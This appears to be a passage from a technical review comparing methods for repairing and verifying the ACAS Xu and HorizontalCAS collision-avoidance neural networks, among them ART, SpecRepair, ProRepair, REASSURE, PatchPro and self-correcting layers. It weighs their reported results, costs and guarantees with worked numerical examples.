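Yang and colleagues compared their method with ART on 35 networks that violated at least one property. They attribute the count of 36 in earlier papers to numerical rounding. Their count matches the 35 different networks in Dong and colleagues' list, which suggests that N(3,3) and N(4,2) both satisfy the original φ2. A repaired network had to satisfy all the properties that apply to it, including those it satisfied before the repair. N(2,9) therefore had to satisfy both φ2 and φ8. Yang and colleagues used the original definition of φ2.

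All the times below are in seconds. Yang and colleagues ran the tests on a computer with a ten-core processor:

| | Networks repaired | Average for 33 regular networks | Range for these networks | N(1,9) | N(2,9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART without splitting | 33 of 35 | 71.4 | 66.5 to 100.3 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| ART with splitting | 35 of 35 | 89.2 | 85.4 to 90.1 | 84.6 | 90.4 |
| Exact sets | 35 of 35 | 65.5 | 7.4 to 230.1 | 7,173.2 | 3,634.9 |

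ART with splitting and the exact method both succeeded on N(1,9), where Dong and colleagues had repaired only nine of the 11 boxes for φ7. The results also go further than Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair of ten slices in N(2,9).

The exact method was faster on average for the regular networks, although its times varied widely. On the two hard cases, it took about two hours and one hour, while ART took about a minute and a half for each. Repairing all 35 networks in sequence would take about 3.6 hours with the exact method and 52 minutes with ART. The hard cases, N(1,9) and N(2,9), would account for 83% of the exact method's total. Trying all six settings for minimal repair would presumably take several times as long as a single run.

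The main advantage of using exact sets seems to be that the repair changes the network less. On sampled inputs, the repaired networks agreed with the originals more often than networks repaired by ART did. Yang and colleagues also plotted the reachable sets of N(2,1) before and after repair. Their method removed the forbidden outputs for φ2 and left the rest of the set nearly unchanged. ART altered the set substantially, even in the regions of φ3 and φ4, where the original network had no violations.

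These plots of reachable sets show which outputs occur, but not which input produces each one. For inputs between 0 and 1, the functions x and 1 − x have the same reachable set but agree only at x = 0.5. Two networks could therefore have identical reachable sets and still advise different turns in most encounters.

Yang and colleagues attribute ART's larger changes to its loose bounds. This is plausible, since a loose bound makes a violation look larger than it is, and splitting improved ART's agreement with the original networks. But the two methods also train differently. ART trains on a worst case for each box and adds a classification loss, while the exact method trains on every unsafe corner with a specific target. A fairer test of exact sets would use the same targets and training procedure in both methods and change only how they compute the sets.

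### The cost of exact sets

Yang and colleagues attribute the long repair times for N(1,9) and N(2,9) to the size of the input regions in φ7 and φ8. By volume, φ7's region is about 5,000 times as large as φ2's and more than 900 times as large as φ8's, again taking φ7's bounds as the full input ranges. But N(1,9) took only twice as long to repair as N(2,9), so volume alone is a poor predictor of repair time. The time also depends on how many linear regions the network has within the input region and how many rounds the repair needs.

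The theoretical estimate is about 2.4 trillion linear regions in five dimensions, far more than a ten-core computer could visit even once in two hours, let alone several times. Since the exact analysis did finish in that time, either the estimate must be far too high for these trained networks or the algorithm can discard most regions without examining them individually.

Exact analysis still does more work than finding a fault requires. A verifier can stop at the first counterexample, as the fastest tool in the 2026 competition did for φ7 in under a second. An exact repair has to find all the unsafe inputs in every round and prove in the last round that none remain. The φ7 result does not show how long such a proof would take, because N(1,9) violates the property. Ladner and colleagues report that the original verification times for ACAS Xu ranged from seconds to days, whereas the competition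 allowed 116 seconds for each instance.

The amount of computation ART needs is more predictable because it limits the number of boxes, but this limit also makes the boxes large. If 5,000 equal boxes covered φ7's region with the same number of cuts along each input, each box would span about 11,000 feet of distance, 65 degrees of each angle and 200 feet per second of each speed. Even the maximum of about 25,000 boxes after 100 epochs would allow only seven or eight intervals for each input. Training may have to simplify the network considerably for the bounds to prove φ7 on boxes this large.

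Neither paper tests a network with more hidden units than the 300 in an ACAS Xu network. Lin and colleagues' collision network has six inputs and 228 hidden units. Yang and colleagues also repaired three networks that control a simulated rocket landing, each with nine inputs and 100 hidden units. They tried five times on each network, and all 15 attempts succeeded, taking between 5 and 44 minutes. For these repairs, they let the rocket start from unsafe corners and penalised unsafe actions instead of training on the nearest permitted output. This test shows that the approach can work with more than five inputs, but not that it can handle a larger network.

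In a larger network, additional hidden units can cut the input region into many more pieces, and computing the exact unsafe set is NP-complete. Additional inputs increase the number of corners, which is also a problem for APRNN. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* instead uses star sets, which are meant to handle high-dimensional sets efficiently. But Yang and colleagues' repair uses the corners as training examples, so a version for high-dimensional inputs would need another way to choose representative points.

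Bounds and exact sets can also be combined, since rough bounds could first rule out the clearly safe boxes and leave the exact analysis for the rest. Yang and colleagues released their code as *Veritex*, a tool that can compute either kind of set and return a repaired network in a standard format. No published test appears to compare this combined approach with ART on all 35 networks.

There also appears to be no direct successor from 2025 or 2026 that retrains ACAS Xu networks on exact reachable sets. Ma and colleagues' more recent method, from 2025, provably repairs whole regions, but they used their own stricter version of φ2. Li and colleagues use sets of inputs and outputs to bound the probability of an unsafe output, and in their ACAS Xu tests they ignored regions smaller than 10⁻⁵. Their approach could help identify the most likely violations for repair, but ignoring the small regions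 would leave the property unproved.

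## Retraining on counterexamples from a verifier

Exact reachable sets and bounds both describe a network's behaviour throughout a region before training begins. It is often cheaper to train on a few counterexamples at a time and let a verifier check the rest of the region. The procedure is a loop:

1. A verifier, or a faster search program, looks for a counterexample.
2. The method adds the counterexample to a list.
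3. Training changes the weights until every input on the list gets a permitted output, while an ordinary loss keeps the network close to its original behaviour.
4. The verifier checks the new network. If it finds another counterexample, the method returns to step 2. If it proves the property, the repair is complete.

Goldberger and colleagues used a similar loop to edit the last layer, and Lin and colleagues used one in one of their experiments, but neither had much success on ACAS Xu. Later versions have worked much better, at least for φ2.

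### A penalty that grows until the fault disappears

SpecRepair, the tool developed by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, trains the network to minimise

λ(θ) + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −f(N(xᵢ))).

Here λ is the ordinary training loss, the xᵢ are the counterexamples, and f is the property's satisfaction function, which is negative when the output is forbidden. A counterexample therefore adds nothing to the loss once its output is permitted.

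Each weight μᵢ starts at 1. If a counterexample still violates the property after a round of training, SpecRepair doubles its weight and trains again. For example, suppose COC scores 0.90 and the next highest advisory scores 0.80, so φ2 fails by 0.10, and the ordinary loss rises by 3 for each unit that COC's score falls. With a weight of 1 or 2, lowering COC's score raises the ordinary loss more than it reduces the penalty, so training doesn't lower it. With a weight of 4, the penalty falls by 4 per unit while the ordinary loss rises by 3, so training lowers COC's score to 0.80. If the penalty used the square of the violation, training would always stop slightly above 0.80, because the penalty's gradient shrinks as the violation does.

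For the ordinary loss, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues sampled inputs uniformly and used the original network's scores as targets.

SpecRepair searches for counterexamples mostly without a verifier. A general-purpose optimiser looks for the input in the property's region with the lowest value of the satisfaction function, and any input with a value below zero is a counterexample. This search is fast but can miss counterexamples, so when it finds none, SpecRepair calls ERAN, a verifier that combines bounds with mixed-integer programming. If ERAN finds a counterexample, training resumes. Usually, one call to the verifier is enough.

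### SpecRepair's results on ACAS Xu

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested SpecRepair on 36 tasks. They repaired φ2 in 33 networks, φ7 in N(1,9) and φ8 in N(2,9), and for the last task they required N(2,9) to satisfy φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4 and φ8 together. They compared SpecRepair with the methods of Dong and colleagues and of Goldberger and colleagues, and with DL2, which adds logical constraints to the training loss but does not prove that the trained network satisfies them. Each method had three hours for each task, and ERAN checked the repaired networks:

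| Method | φ2 (33 tasks) | φ7, φ8 and the combined task | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 0 of 3 | 573 seconds |
| Dong and colleagues | 29 | 0 of 3 | 10 seconds |
| DL2 | 3 | 0 of 3 | About 3 hours |
| Goldberger and colleagues | 0 | 0 of 3 | About 3 hours |

Dong and colleagues' method repaired one more network than SpecRepair and was far faster, although SpecRepair's networks usually stayed closer to the originals. SpecRepair failed on N(2,5), N(2,6), N(3,6), N(3,9) and N(5,5), while Dong and colleagues' method failed on N(2,4), N(3,2), N(3,4) and N(5,6). Each of the 33 networks was therefore repaired by at least one of the two methods.

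In Dong and colleagues' own tests, the method repaired φ8 completely and failed to repair φ2 on three other networks, N(3,9), N(4,6) and N(4,8). Here ERAN could not decide whether the φ8 repair had worked. Whether a network is listed as repairable therefore depends as much on the settings and the verifier as on the method.

SpecRepair failed on eight tasks. It ran out of time on six, including φ8 and the combined task. On the other two, N(3,6) and the φ7 task, ERAN stopped without an answer. Neither outcome proves that repair is impossible. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues note that a longer time limit inside ERAN could avoid the second outcome, but they kept its default settings. SpecRepair may therefore have produced a network that satisfies φ7 without ERAN being able to prove it.

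### Repair as robust optimisation

The loop might also go on finding counterexamples forever, which a time limit would hide. Boetius and colleagues study this possibility by treating repair as robust optimisation, the search for the best solution that satisfies a constraint for every member of an infinite set. In repair, the set contains every input in the property's region. The loop solves a series of easier problems, each with constraints only for the counterexamples found so far.

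If the loop ends and each round of training found the best weights for its list of counterexamples, the final network is the best possible repair. Any network that satisfies the whole property also satisfies the constraints from the list, so it cannot be better than the best network for that list. If that network also satisfies the whole property, no valid repair can be better. Training by gradient descent may stop before it reaches the best weights, so a repaired ACAS Xu network does not come with this guarantee.

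Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop always ends for some simple models if the verifier returns the worst counterexample, the input where the satisfaction function is lowest. For example, with a linear model with five inputs, a property that is one linear inequality, and a box-shaped region, the worst counterexample lies at one of the box's 32 corners. If the verifier returns a corner that is already on the list, training has already corrected the output there, and because no point in the region is worse, the property holds everywhere. The verifier can return at most 32 different corners, so the loop ends by the 33rd check.

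The same reasoning applies to a single ReLU unit. If all its inputs but one stay fixed, its output either never falls or never rises as the remaining input increases, so some corner of the box is always a worst point.

### When the loop never ends

If a property's input region is unbounded, the loop may run forever. Boetius and colleagues give an example with one input x, one adjustable parameter θ, and two outputs, ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x). The outputs must add up to at least 1 for every real number x. The ordinary loss is the first output, which is zero when θ is zero or more, so training moves θ toward those values.

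Suppose that θ starts at 0. The input x = 0 is a counterexample because both outputs are zero. Training can correct it by raising θ to 1, but both outputs are then zero at x = 1. Raising θ to 2 corrects that input and creates the same fault at x = 2, and so on. Setting θ to −1 would remove every counterexample, because the first output would then be 1 for every x. But that value has a higher ordinary loss, and for any finite list of counterexamples training can find a value that corrects them all with a lower loss.

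The example is artificial. Boetius and colleagues also describe a ReLU network with a standard structure on which the loop never ends, though in that case they let the repair change only one of the network's parameters. These examples show that the loop can run forever, but they give little evidence of how often it would do so in practice.

Boetius and colleagues leave open whether the retraining loop must end for ReLU networks with bounded input regions, even with a verifier that always returns the worst counterexample. The ACAS Xu networks fall into this category. Although φ2 sets no upper limit on distance, each network accepts only a limited range of inputs, so counterexamples cannot move off towards infinity. The proof for linear models does not cover these networks, because the worst counterexample of a ReLU network may lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights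 change.

Most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find, and with these the loop may never finish, even for a linear model on a bounded region. Suppose the output θ − x must be at least zero for every x between 0 and 1, so θ must be at least 1. Suppose also that training picks the θ closest to zero that satisfies the counterexamples found so far. If the verifier returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, one round of training completes the repair. A verifier that may return any counterexample could give 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. Training would raise θ to each of these values in turn, so θ would approach 1/2 and never reach 1.

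A small safety margin prevents this. In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues required the satisfaction function to reach at least 0.0001 at each counterexample instead of zero. In the linear example, θ would then rise by more than 0.0001 in every round, so the loop would end after at most 10,000 rounds.

A similar argument covers ReLU networks on bounded regions, provided that every round of training succeeds and the weights stay within fixed limits. Those limits restrict how steeply the satisfaction function can change. Its value is at least 0.0001 at every old counterexample and below zero at a new one, so the new one must lie at least a fixed distance from all the old ones. A bounded region can hold only finitely many points that far apart, which limits the number of rounds. In five dimensions, this limit is far too large to be useful, but the argument suggests that slow verification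 and unsuccessful training are more serious risks for ACAS Xu than an endless supply of counterexamples.

### Worst counterexamples compared with quick ones

Boetius and colleagues tested whether the choice of counterexample matters in practice. They repaired φ2 in all 34 networks that they found to violate it, using SpecRepair's training method and a limit of three hours for each network. Each search returned a single counterexample, so that only the kind of counterexample varied, not the number:

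| Source of counterexamples | Networks repaired | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier that returns the worst counterexample | 28 of 34 | 6 |
| Verifier that stops at the first counterexample | 34 of 34 | 0 |
| SpecAttack, followed by the verifier that stops early | 34 of 34 | 0 |

Both verifiers were versions of ERAN, which splits the region and searches the parts in parallel. It can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample in any part, but it has to search every part to find the worst one. Repair with the worst counterexamples usually took fewer rounds, but the rounds were slower. In most cases, repair was faster with the verifier that stopped early, even though its theoretical guarantee was weaker.

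SpecAttack, SpecRepair's own search program, found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the verifier that stopped early, but this shortened the whole repair less than Boetius and colleagues had expected. Its counterexamples sometimes led to more rounds of training or to a final network that took longer to verify. Boetius and colleagues also tried an attack that follows the gradient from ten random starting points. It generally failed to find counterexamples in the ACAS Xu networks, although it greatly sped up repair of an image classifier.

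Bauer-Marquart and colleagues had come to the opposite view about worst counterexamples. They found that repair succeeded more often if their optimiser continued to the lowest value instead of stopping at the first value below zero. The two findings are compatible because a fast optimiser needs little extra time to find a worse counterexample, whereas a verifier has to search the entire region to find one.

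The new experiments also succeeded on all five φ2 tasks that SpecRepair had failed. Boetius and colleagues attribute their higher success rate to better interaction between the training program and the verifier. They saw no sign of an endless loop, even in failed runs. But they did not test φ7 or φ8, so their perfect score applies only to a property that never requires a change of advisory.

### Training the early layers towards a safe box

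SpecRepair adjusts all the weights to correct the final scores. ProRepair, introduced by Ma and colleagues, keeps the last part of the network fixed and trains the earlier layers. They argue that changing the last layers alters how the network maps features to outputs for every input, which can damage its performance. If those layers stay the same, features that led to a permitted output before the repair still lead to one afterwards. The repair then only has to change the features of inputs that produce a forbidden output.

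For a small network, the fixed part contains one layer of ReLU units. In an ACAS Xu network, it receives 50 features from earlier layers. To correct a single counterexample, ProRepair searches this 50-dimensional space for a small box where every point leads to a permitted output.

An example with two features shows how it finds one. Suppose that the fixed part permits an output only if the first feature is at least as large as the second, and that the counterexample has features (0.2, 0.5). ProRepair draws a box around this point that extends 0.1 in each direction, and computes a lower bound on the difference between the two features. While the bound is negative, it moves the centre of the box to the best point inside the current box:

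| Centre of the box | First feature minus second, at the centre | Lowest value in the box |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5) | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Every point in the last box is safe. ProRepair then trains the early layers to move the counterexample's features from (0.2, 0.5) towards the box's centre at (0.5, 0.2). If the features come within 0.1 of the centre, they lie inside the box, so the output is permitted.

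The third centre would already correct the counterexample, but some points in the box around it are unsafe. In their pointwise experiments, Ma and colleagues compared the safe box with a single target point found by following the gradient. The box gave better results on similar faulty inputs that were not used in the repair.

Another reason ProRepair aims for the centre of the box instead of its nearest edge is that training could otherwise stall just outside the box, because the distance to the box falls towards zero as the features approach the edge. The distance to the centre is still at least 0.1 there, so it continues to guide the training.

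### Splitting the regions that remain unproved

To repair a whole region, Ma and colleagues combine this training with verification:

1. For each region, a program called auto-LiRPA computes linear lower bounds on how well the network meets each of the property's inequalities.
2. If some of the bounds are negative, ProRepair finds the input where they are lowest in total and runs the network on it. If the output is forbidden, this input is a counterexample. If the output is permitted, the bounds were too loose to locate a real fault.
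3. ProRepair finds a safe box for each counterexample and trains the early layers on all of them together.
4. It computes new bounds for every region. If none of them is negative, they prove that the property holds and the repair ends.
5. Otherwise, it cuts each unproved region in half and continues from step 3, using the counterexamples found with the latest bounds. It stops without a repair if the number of regions exceeds 10,000.

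Each round trains only on the latest counterexamples, so it could bring back a fault that an earlier round corrected. Such a fault cannot lead to a false claim of success, because the final proof covers all the regions.

ProRepair multiplies the region's width along each input by that input's estimated effect on the unproved inequalities, then cuts the input with the largest product. With this rule, it repaired all 36 networks in Ma and colleagues' ACAS Xu test, with an average of 150 regions and 4.4 seconds per network. When it always cut the widest input instead, it repaired 34 of them, with an average of 358 regions and 7.5 seconds.

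The bounds alone had difficulty proving some of the harder cases. Ma and colleagues therefore also called a complete verifier, one that can always decide whether a property holds if it has enough time. They called it when the number of regions reached 100 and each time that number doubled. The final counts follow this schedule closely:

| Regions at the end | Networks |
|---|---|
| 22 to 62 | 4 |
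| 101 to 142 | 24 |
| 202 to 268 | 5 |
| 413 to 445 | 3 |

No network finished with between 143 and 201 regions, or between 269 and 412. The complete verifier probably supplied the final proof for most of the 32 networks that ended with more than 100 regions. Many of them may have satisfied the property earlier, before they were checked with a strong enough verifier. The number of regions is therefore a poor measure of how hard a network was to repair.

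### The comparison with APRNN

Ma and colleagues compared ProRepair with APRNN, Tao and colleagues' linear-programming tool, on their strict version of φ2, which requires the network to advise COC throughout the region:

| | ProRepair | APRNN |
|---|---|---|
| Networks repaired | 36 of 36 | 8 of 36 |
| Time for each successful repair | 0.9 to 20.9 seconds | 19.7 to 26.1 seconds |
| Division of the region | 22 to 445 parts, chosen during repair | More than 500 parts, chosen in advance |

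ProRepair was also faster on each of the eight networks that both tools repaired, although on N(4,9) the difference was only about two seconds.

The comparison shows the advantage of dividing the input space during repair. APRNN needs each part to lie inside a single linear region, so Ma and colleagues had to divide the space before running APRNN. ProRepair has no such requirement and divides only the regions it has not yet proved safe.

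The score of 36 to 8 is still weak evidence about how well APRNN could do. Ma and colleagues ran both tools, and they chose how to divide the region for APRNN, which layers it could edit and how far its weights could change. With different settings, APRNN might have repaired more networks.

Ma and colleagues describe APRNN as the best existing method for repairing whole regions, but their ACAS Xu comparison did not include retraining methods. ART, Boetius and colleagues' loop, and the method based on exact reachable sets had each repaired every network that violated the original φ2. ProRepair's result is new because it covers a stricter property and because repairs took an average of 4.4 seconds per network, compared with more than a minute for ART. These times are only roughly comparable because the hardware and the property differed.

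ProRepair's training also has no term that preserves the network's behaviour on other inputs. It pulls the counterexamples towards safe features, and only the unchanged last layers protect the rest of the input space. In the image tests, average accuracy usually fell by only about two percentage points. But the ACAS Xu repair forces COC throughout one region by changing early layers that every input passes through. Without a measure of drawdown for these networks, the image results are not enough to show that the advice elsewhere stayed the same.

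### Repair from samples without a proof

BIRDNN, described by Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, does not use the verifier. It draws random inputs from the parts of a region where the network violates its property, and sorts them into correct and incorrect ones. If every input there is incorrect, it widens the area slightly until it includes some correct ones.

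BIRDNN can then repair the network in one of two ways. It can retrain the network to give each incorrect input the same output as the nearest correct input. Or it can look for the hidden units that behave most differently on correct and incorrect inputs, and adjust only their weights with particle swarm optimisation, as CARE does. The first method makes sense for ACAS Xu because nearby encounters often need the same advisory, but the nearest correct input may lie across a boundary where the best advisory changes.

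Liang and colleagues report that BIRDNN repaired ACAS Xu networks much more efficiently than earlier tools. They describe the outcome in terms of probability, as "probably approximated correct". Suppose that 90% of the sampled inputs were correct before the repair, and that the repair broke 1% of those and corrected 95% of the rest. A randomly chosen input would then satisfy the property with a probability of about 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 98.6%. As with CARE, this is an estimate, and sampling more inputs cannot prove that the network always satisfies the property.

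## Adding a patch or a correcting layer

Editing or retraining changes weights that the network uses for every input, so a repair in one region can alter the advice elsewhere. Some methods avoid this by leaving the original weights alone and adding a patch or a correcting layer. A patch is a small extra network that changes the scores in the faulty part of the input space. A correcting layer comes after the last layer and rearranges the scores whenever they break a property.

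### A patch for one linear region

REASSURE, a tool by Fu and Li, uses the fact that the network is a single linear function f(x) inside each linear region. For a faulty region, it looks for a second linear function p(x) so that f(x) + p(x) satisfies the property throughout the region. A linear program picks the p whose largest value in the region is as small as possible. A solution always exists for a single region, because p could at worst replace the network's output with one fixed permitted output.

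REASSURE sizes the patch with a small linear program, without listing the region's corners. Suppose strong right must score at least as high as weak right. The linear program finds the point in the region where strong right trails by the most. If the gap there is 0.3, raising strong right's score by 0.3 relative to weak right's is enough for the whole region. REASSURE can therefore patch regions with 784 inputs, which have far too many corners to list.

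Adding p(x) everywhere would change the scores for all other inputs too. REASSURE prevents this with a support function, which is 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it. Linear inequalities of the form aᵢx ≤ bᵢ mark the region's boundaries. For each one, REASSURE computes

s(zᵢ) = ReLU(γzᵢ + 1) − ReLU(γzᵢ), where zᵢ = bᵢ − aᵢx.

This is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it fails by 1/γ or more, with a straight slope in between. For n inequalities, the support function is

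g(x) = ReLU(s(z₁) + … + s(zₙ) − n + 1),

which equals 1 only where all of them hold. The patch combines g and p:

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K).

K is at least as large as the absolute value of p at every input. Inside the region, g is 1 and h equals p. Where g is 0, both terms are 0, so the patch has no effect.

The one-input network f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1) shows how the patch fades. Its output must not exceed 0.8 for x between 0 and 2. In the linear region from 0 to 1, p(x) = −0.2x corrects the fault. With γ = 10 and K = 0.4, the result is:

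| x | Original output | Support | Patch | Patched output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.8 | −0.124 | 0.856 |
| 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.01 | 0.94 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The region from 1 to 2 is still faulty up to x = 1.2 and needs its own patch, for example 0.2x − 0.4. Both patches equal −0.2 at x = 1, so adding them would lower the output there to 0.6. REASSURE avoids this by applying the first patch to both regions, then adding only the difference between the two patches in the region from 1 to 2.

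### What the patch guarantees

Fu and Li prove that the patched network satisfies the property in every patched region if γ is large enough. Neighbouring regions that were correct stay correct, and regions that do not touch a patched one keep exactly the same outputs. The patched network is also continuous, whereas a decoupled network's output can jump. But there is no formula for how large γ must be, which Fu and Li leave to future work.

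REASSURE does not fix faults in linear regions it has not patched, so proving a property for its whole input region also requires finding every faulty linear region. The proof also assumes that the property has no "or". φ8 has one, because it allows either COC or weak left. If the patch for one linear region enforced COC and the patch for the next enforced weak left, the network could still give a forbidden advisory in the narrow strip where the patches meet.

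### The HorizontalCAS experiment

Fu and Li tested REASSURE on the HorizontalCAS network N(1,4), which they describe as the network for 20 seconds before loss of vertical separation. Their property requires the network to advise "strong right" when the intruder is near and approaching from the left. They found 87 faulty linear regions and repaired some or all of them with REASSURE and with PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool. To measure side effects, they counted how many of 79 correct linear regions became faulty under the mirror-image property, which requires "strong left" for an intruder from the right.

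| | REASSURE, 10 regions | PRDNN, 10 regions | REASSURE, 87 regions | PRDNN, 87 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct regions that became faulty | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Average change on the training data | 0.0000 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 0.0014 |
| Average change in the property's region | 0.000 | 0.316 | 0.459 | 0.466 |
| Accuracy on the training data (97.9% before) | 98.1% | 89.6% | 97.8% | 85.6% |
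| Time in seconds | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.0 |

Both tools repaired every region they were given. When given all 87 regions, they changed the scores in the property's region by about the same amount, and neither broke any of the mirror-image regions. They differed mainly in accuracy, meaning agreement with the lookup table, which fell by 12.3 percentage points with PRDNN and by only 0.1 with REASSURE. These PRDNN results are for edits to the first hidden layer. Edits to the last hidden layer did much worse, breaking 66% of the mirror-image regions and reducing accuracy to 70.5%.

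The difference in speed is less informative because PRDNN spent 25.3 of its 26.0 seconds listing corners with a general-purpose program that Fu and Li had added, and 0.7 seconds solving its linear program. Neither time appears to include the search for the linear regions.

REASSURE's accuracy was 98.1% after 50 patches and 97.8% after 87. Since patches barely affect inputs outside their regions, the drop suggests that the lookup table's advisory is not strong right everywhere the property requires it.

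### Growth and generalization

Each patch corrects one linear region, so a similar fault in the next region needs another patch. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Fu and Li patched 10, 20, 50 and 100 test images that a network had misread. Accuracy on the test set rose from 98.0% to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0% respectively. With 10,000 test images, these are the gains expected from correcting only the patched images.

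The network also grows with every patch. In the HorizontalCAS experiment, removing redundant inequalities reduced the average number per region from 125 to 3.28, and a patch then needed 66 new parameters on average. At that rate, 87 patches add about 5,700 parameters to a network that had about 3,000. PRDNN doubles the network's size regardless of how many faults it repairs, so REASSURE needs more space than PRDNN when more than about 45 regions are faulty.

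A patch for an ACAS Xu network would be larger because the network has five inputs instead of three. By the same count, a patch for a region with six boundaries needs 132 parameters, and about 100 such patches would double the network's size.

REASSURE can also attach a patch to a hidden layer, so that the patch acts on inputs with similar features. This may correct more undiscovered faults, and it usually takes fewer parameters. But inputs far from the fault can have similar features too, so they are no longer guaranteed to keep their original outputs.

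### One patch for a whole property

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents PatchPro, a tool that can use a single patch for a property's entire region. An indicator checks whether an input lies in the region, which for φ2 only means comparing its values with fixed limits. If the input is in the region, PatchPro adds the patch's scores to those of the original network.

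The patch is a small neural network. PatchPro trains it using bounds from DeepPoly, much as ART trains a whole network, until the bounds prove that the original network and patch together satisfy the property.

Chi and colleagues tested PatchPro on φ2 with 35 ACAS Xu networks, giving each a patch as large as the network itself. They used 500 counterexamples from each network for the repair, although PatchPro itself does not need them, and 5,000 others to test generalization. A separate set of 5,000 inputs showed how often the repair changed the network's prediction. The averages were:

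| | Counterexamples corrected | Other counterexamples corrected | Predictions changed | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchPro | 100% | 100% | 0.0% | 21.4 |
| ART | 100% | 100% | 5.2% | 16.8 |
| CARE | 95.8% | 95.5% | 13.4% | 20.0 |
| PRDNN | 100% | 97.3% | 88.8% | 4.2 |
| REASSURE | 100% | 92.2% | 85.1% | 540.9 |

PatchPro's zero in the third column may be weak evidence, because Chi and colleagues do not say where the test inputs came from. If they sampled the full input range uniformly, only about one of the 5,000 inputs would lie in φ2's region, and the patch is switched off everywhere else. The zero would then not measure changes inside the region. Like Dong and colleagues, they also define a prediction as the output with the highest score, which here is the lowest-ranked advisory.

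REASSURE changed 85.1% of predictions, which is hard to reconcile with its guarantee that each patch acts on one linear region. Chi and colleagues do not explain the result. The value of γ may have been too small, so that the patches spread well beyond their regions. This would also help explain why REASSURE corrected 92.2% of the other counterexamples here but generalized poorly in their tests on handwritten digits. In those tests, it corrected between 0.3% and 50.9% of new adversarial examples close to the patched ones, usually less than 15%.

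The 35 networks include N(3,3), which probably satisfies the original φ2, so it is unclear which version of the property the experiment used. The same doubt applies to CARE's own tests.

### A layer that reorders the scores

The self-correcting layer by Leino and colleagues checks the scores each time the network runs and corrects them if necessary, rather than looking for faults in advance. It works with properties that restrict only the order of the scores, as nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties do. The remaining one sets a fixed limit on COC's score.

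Take the earlier φ2 example, in which COC has the highest score and the network advises weak left, the advisory with the lowest. The layer works as follows:

1. It checks which properties apply to the input. Here, only φ2 does.
2. It checks whether the scores satisfy them. They do not, because COC ranks last.
3. It lists the ways to satisfy φ2. COC must score lower than weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. The layer puts the options that keep weak left as the advisory at the front of the list.
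4. It takes the first option that contains no contradiction. Contradictions can arise when several properties apply at once, for example if one needs COC below weak left and another needs the reverse. Suppose that the layer chooses "COC below strong right".
5. It ranks the five advisories to fit this requirement and assigns the original five scores in the new order.

One possible result is:

| | COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right |
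|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| After | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The advisory is still weak left. Leino and colleagues prove that the layer keeps the network's advisory whenever the properties permit an order that ranks it first. The layer can therefore replace a correct advisory with a wrong one only if the properties forbid the correct one.

This guarantee applies to one input at a time. In the earlier example with two estimates of the aircraft's state, this correction would still switch the full system's advisory from weak left to COC.

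φ8 sometimes forces a change even for a single input. If N(2,9) gives strong left the lowest score, the layer has to put COC or weak left first instead. Its rule for choosing between options is to keep the original advisory where possible, which is no help here. The layer also has no access to the lookup table, so the advisory it picks may satisfy φ8 and still be the wrong one.

### Results for the self-correcting layer

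With the layer added, all 36 networks that Leino and colleagues counted as unsafe provably satisfied whichever of the nine properties applied to them. The other nine networks remained safe. The proof follows from how the layer works and needs no training or verifier.

The corrected networks gave the same advisory as the originals on every test input, compared with about 94% of inputs for networks trained with ART. Each network's test set contained 5,000 inputs sampled uniformly from its input range and labeled with the original network's advisories. None of the original networks violated a property on these inputs in a way that required a different advisory, so this result does not show how often the layer would change the advisory in the regions where φ7 or φ8 applies.

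The layer added an average of 0.26 milliseconds to each decision, which made the network up to eight times slower. At that rate, correcting 400 states one after another would take about a tenth of a second, which is acceptable because ACAS Xu has one second between advisories. However, Leino and colleagues measured the delay on a powerful graphics card, not on an aircraft's computer.

The added time depends mainly on the number of possible outputs, not on the size of the network. For an image classifier with about 24 million parameters and 100 classes, it was only 0.82 milliseconds.

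### Later verification and memory on board

A network patched by REASSURE is still an ordinary ReLU network, so any verifier for such networks can check it, but the check may take much longer than it did before patching. Each patch adds two ReLU units for every boundary, two for every score and one for the support function. The 87 patches in the HorizontalCAS experiment add about 1,500 units to a network that had 125. A large γ also makes the patches very steep at their edges, which may loosen a verifier's bounds.

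With PatchPro, the original network and the patch together form one ReLU network inside the property's region, which a verifier can check. For ACAS Xu, this network has about twice as many units as the original. The scores can jump at the edge of the region, so a verifier has to treat the inside and outside separately. Outside the region, the original network is unchanged, so earlier proofs about inputs there still hold. For example, a proof about intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away would remain valid after a patch for φ2, which applies only beyond about 55,948 feet.

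The self-correcting layer makes a verifier unnecessary for the nine properties it enforces. But to prove anything else about the corrected network, a verifier would have to model the layer too. Even the limit on COC's score may need a new proof, because the layer can give COC a score that the original network gave to another advisory.

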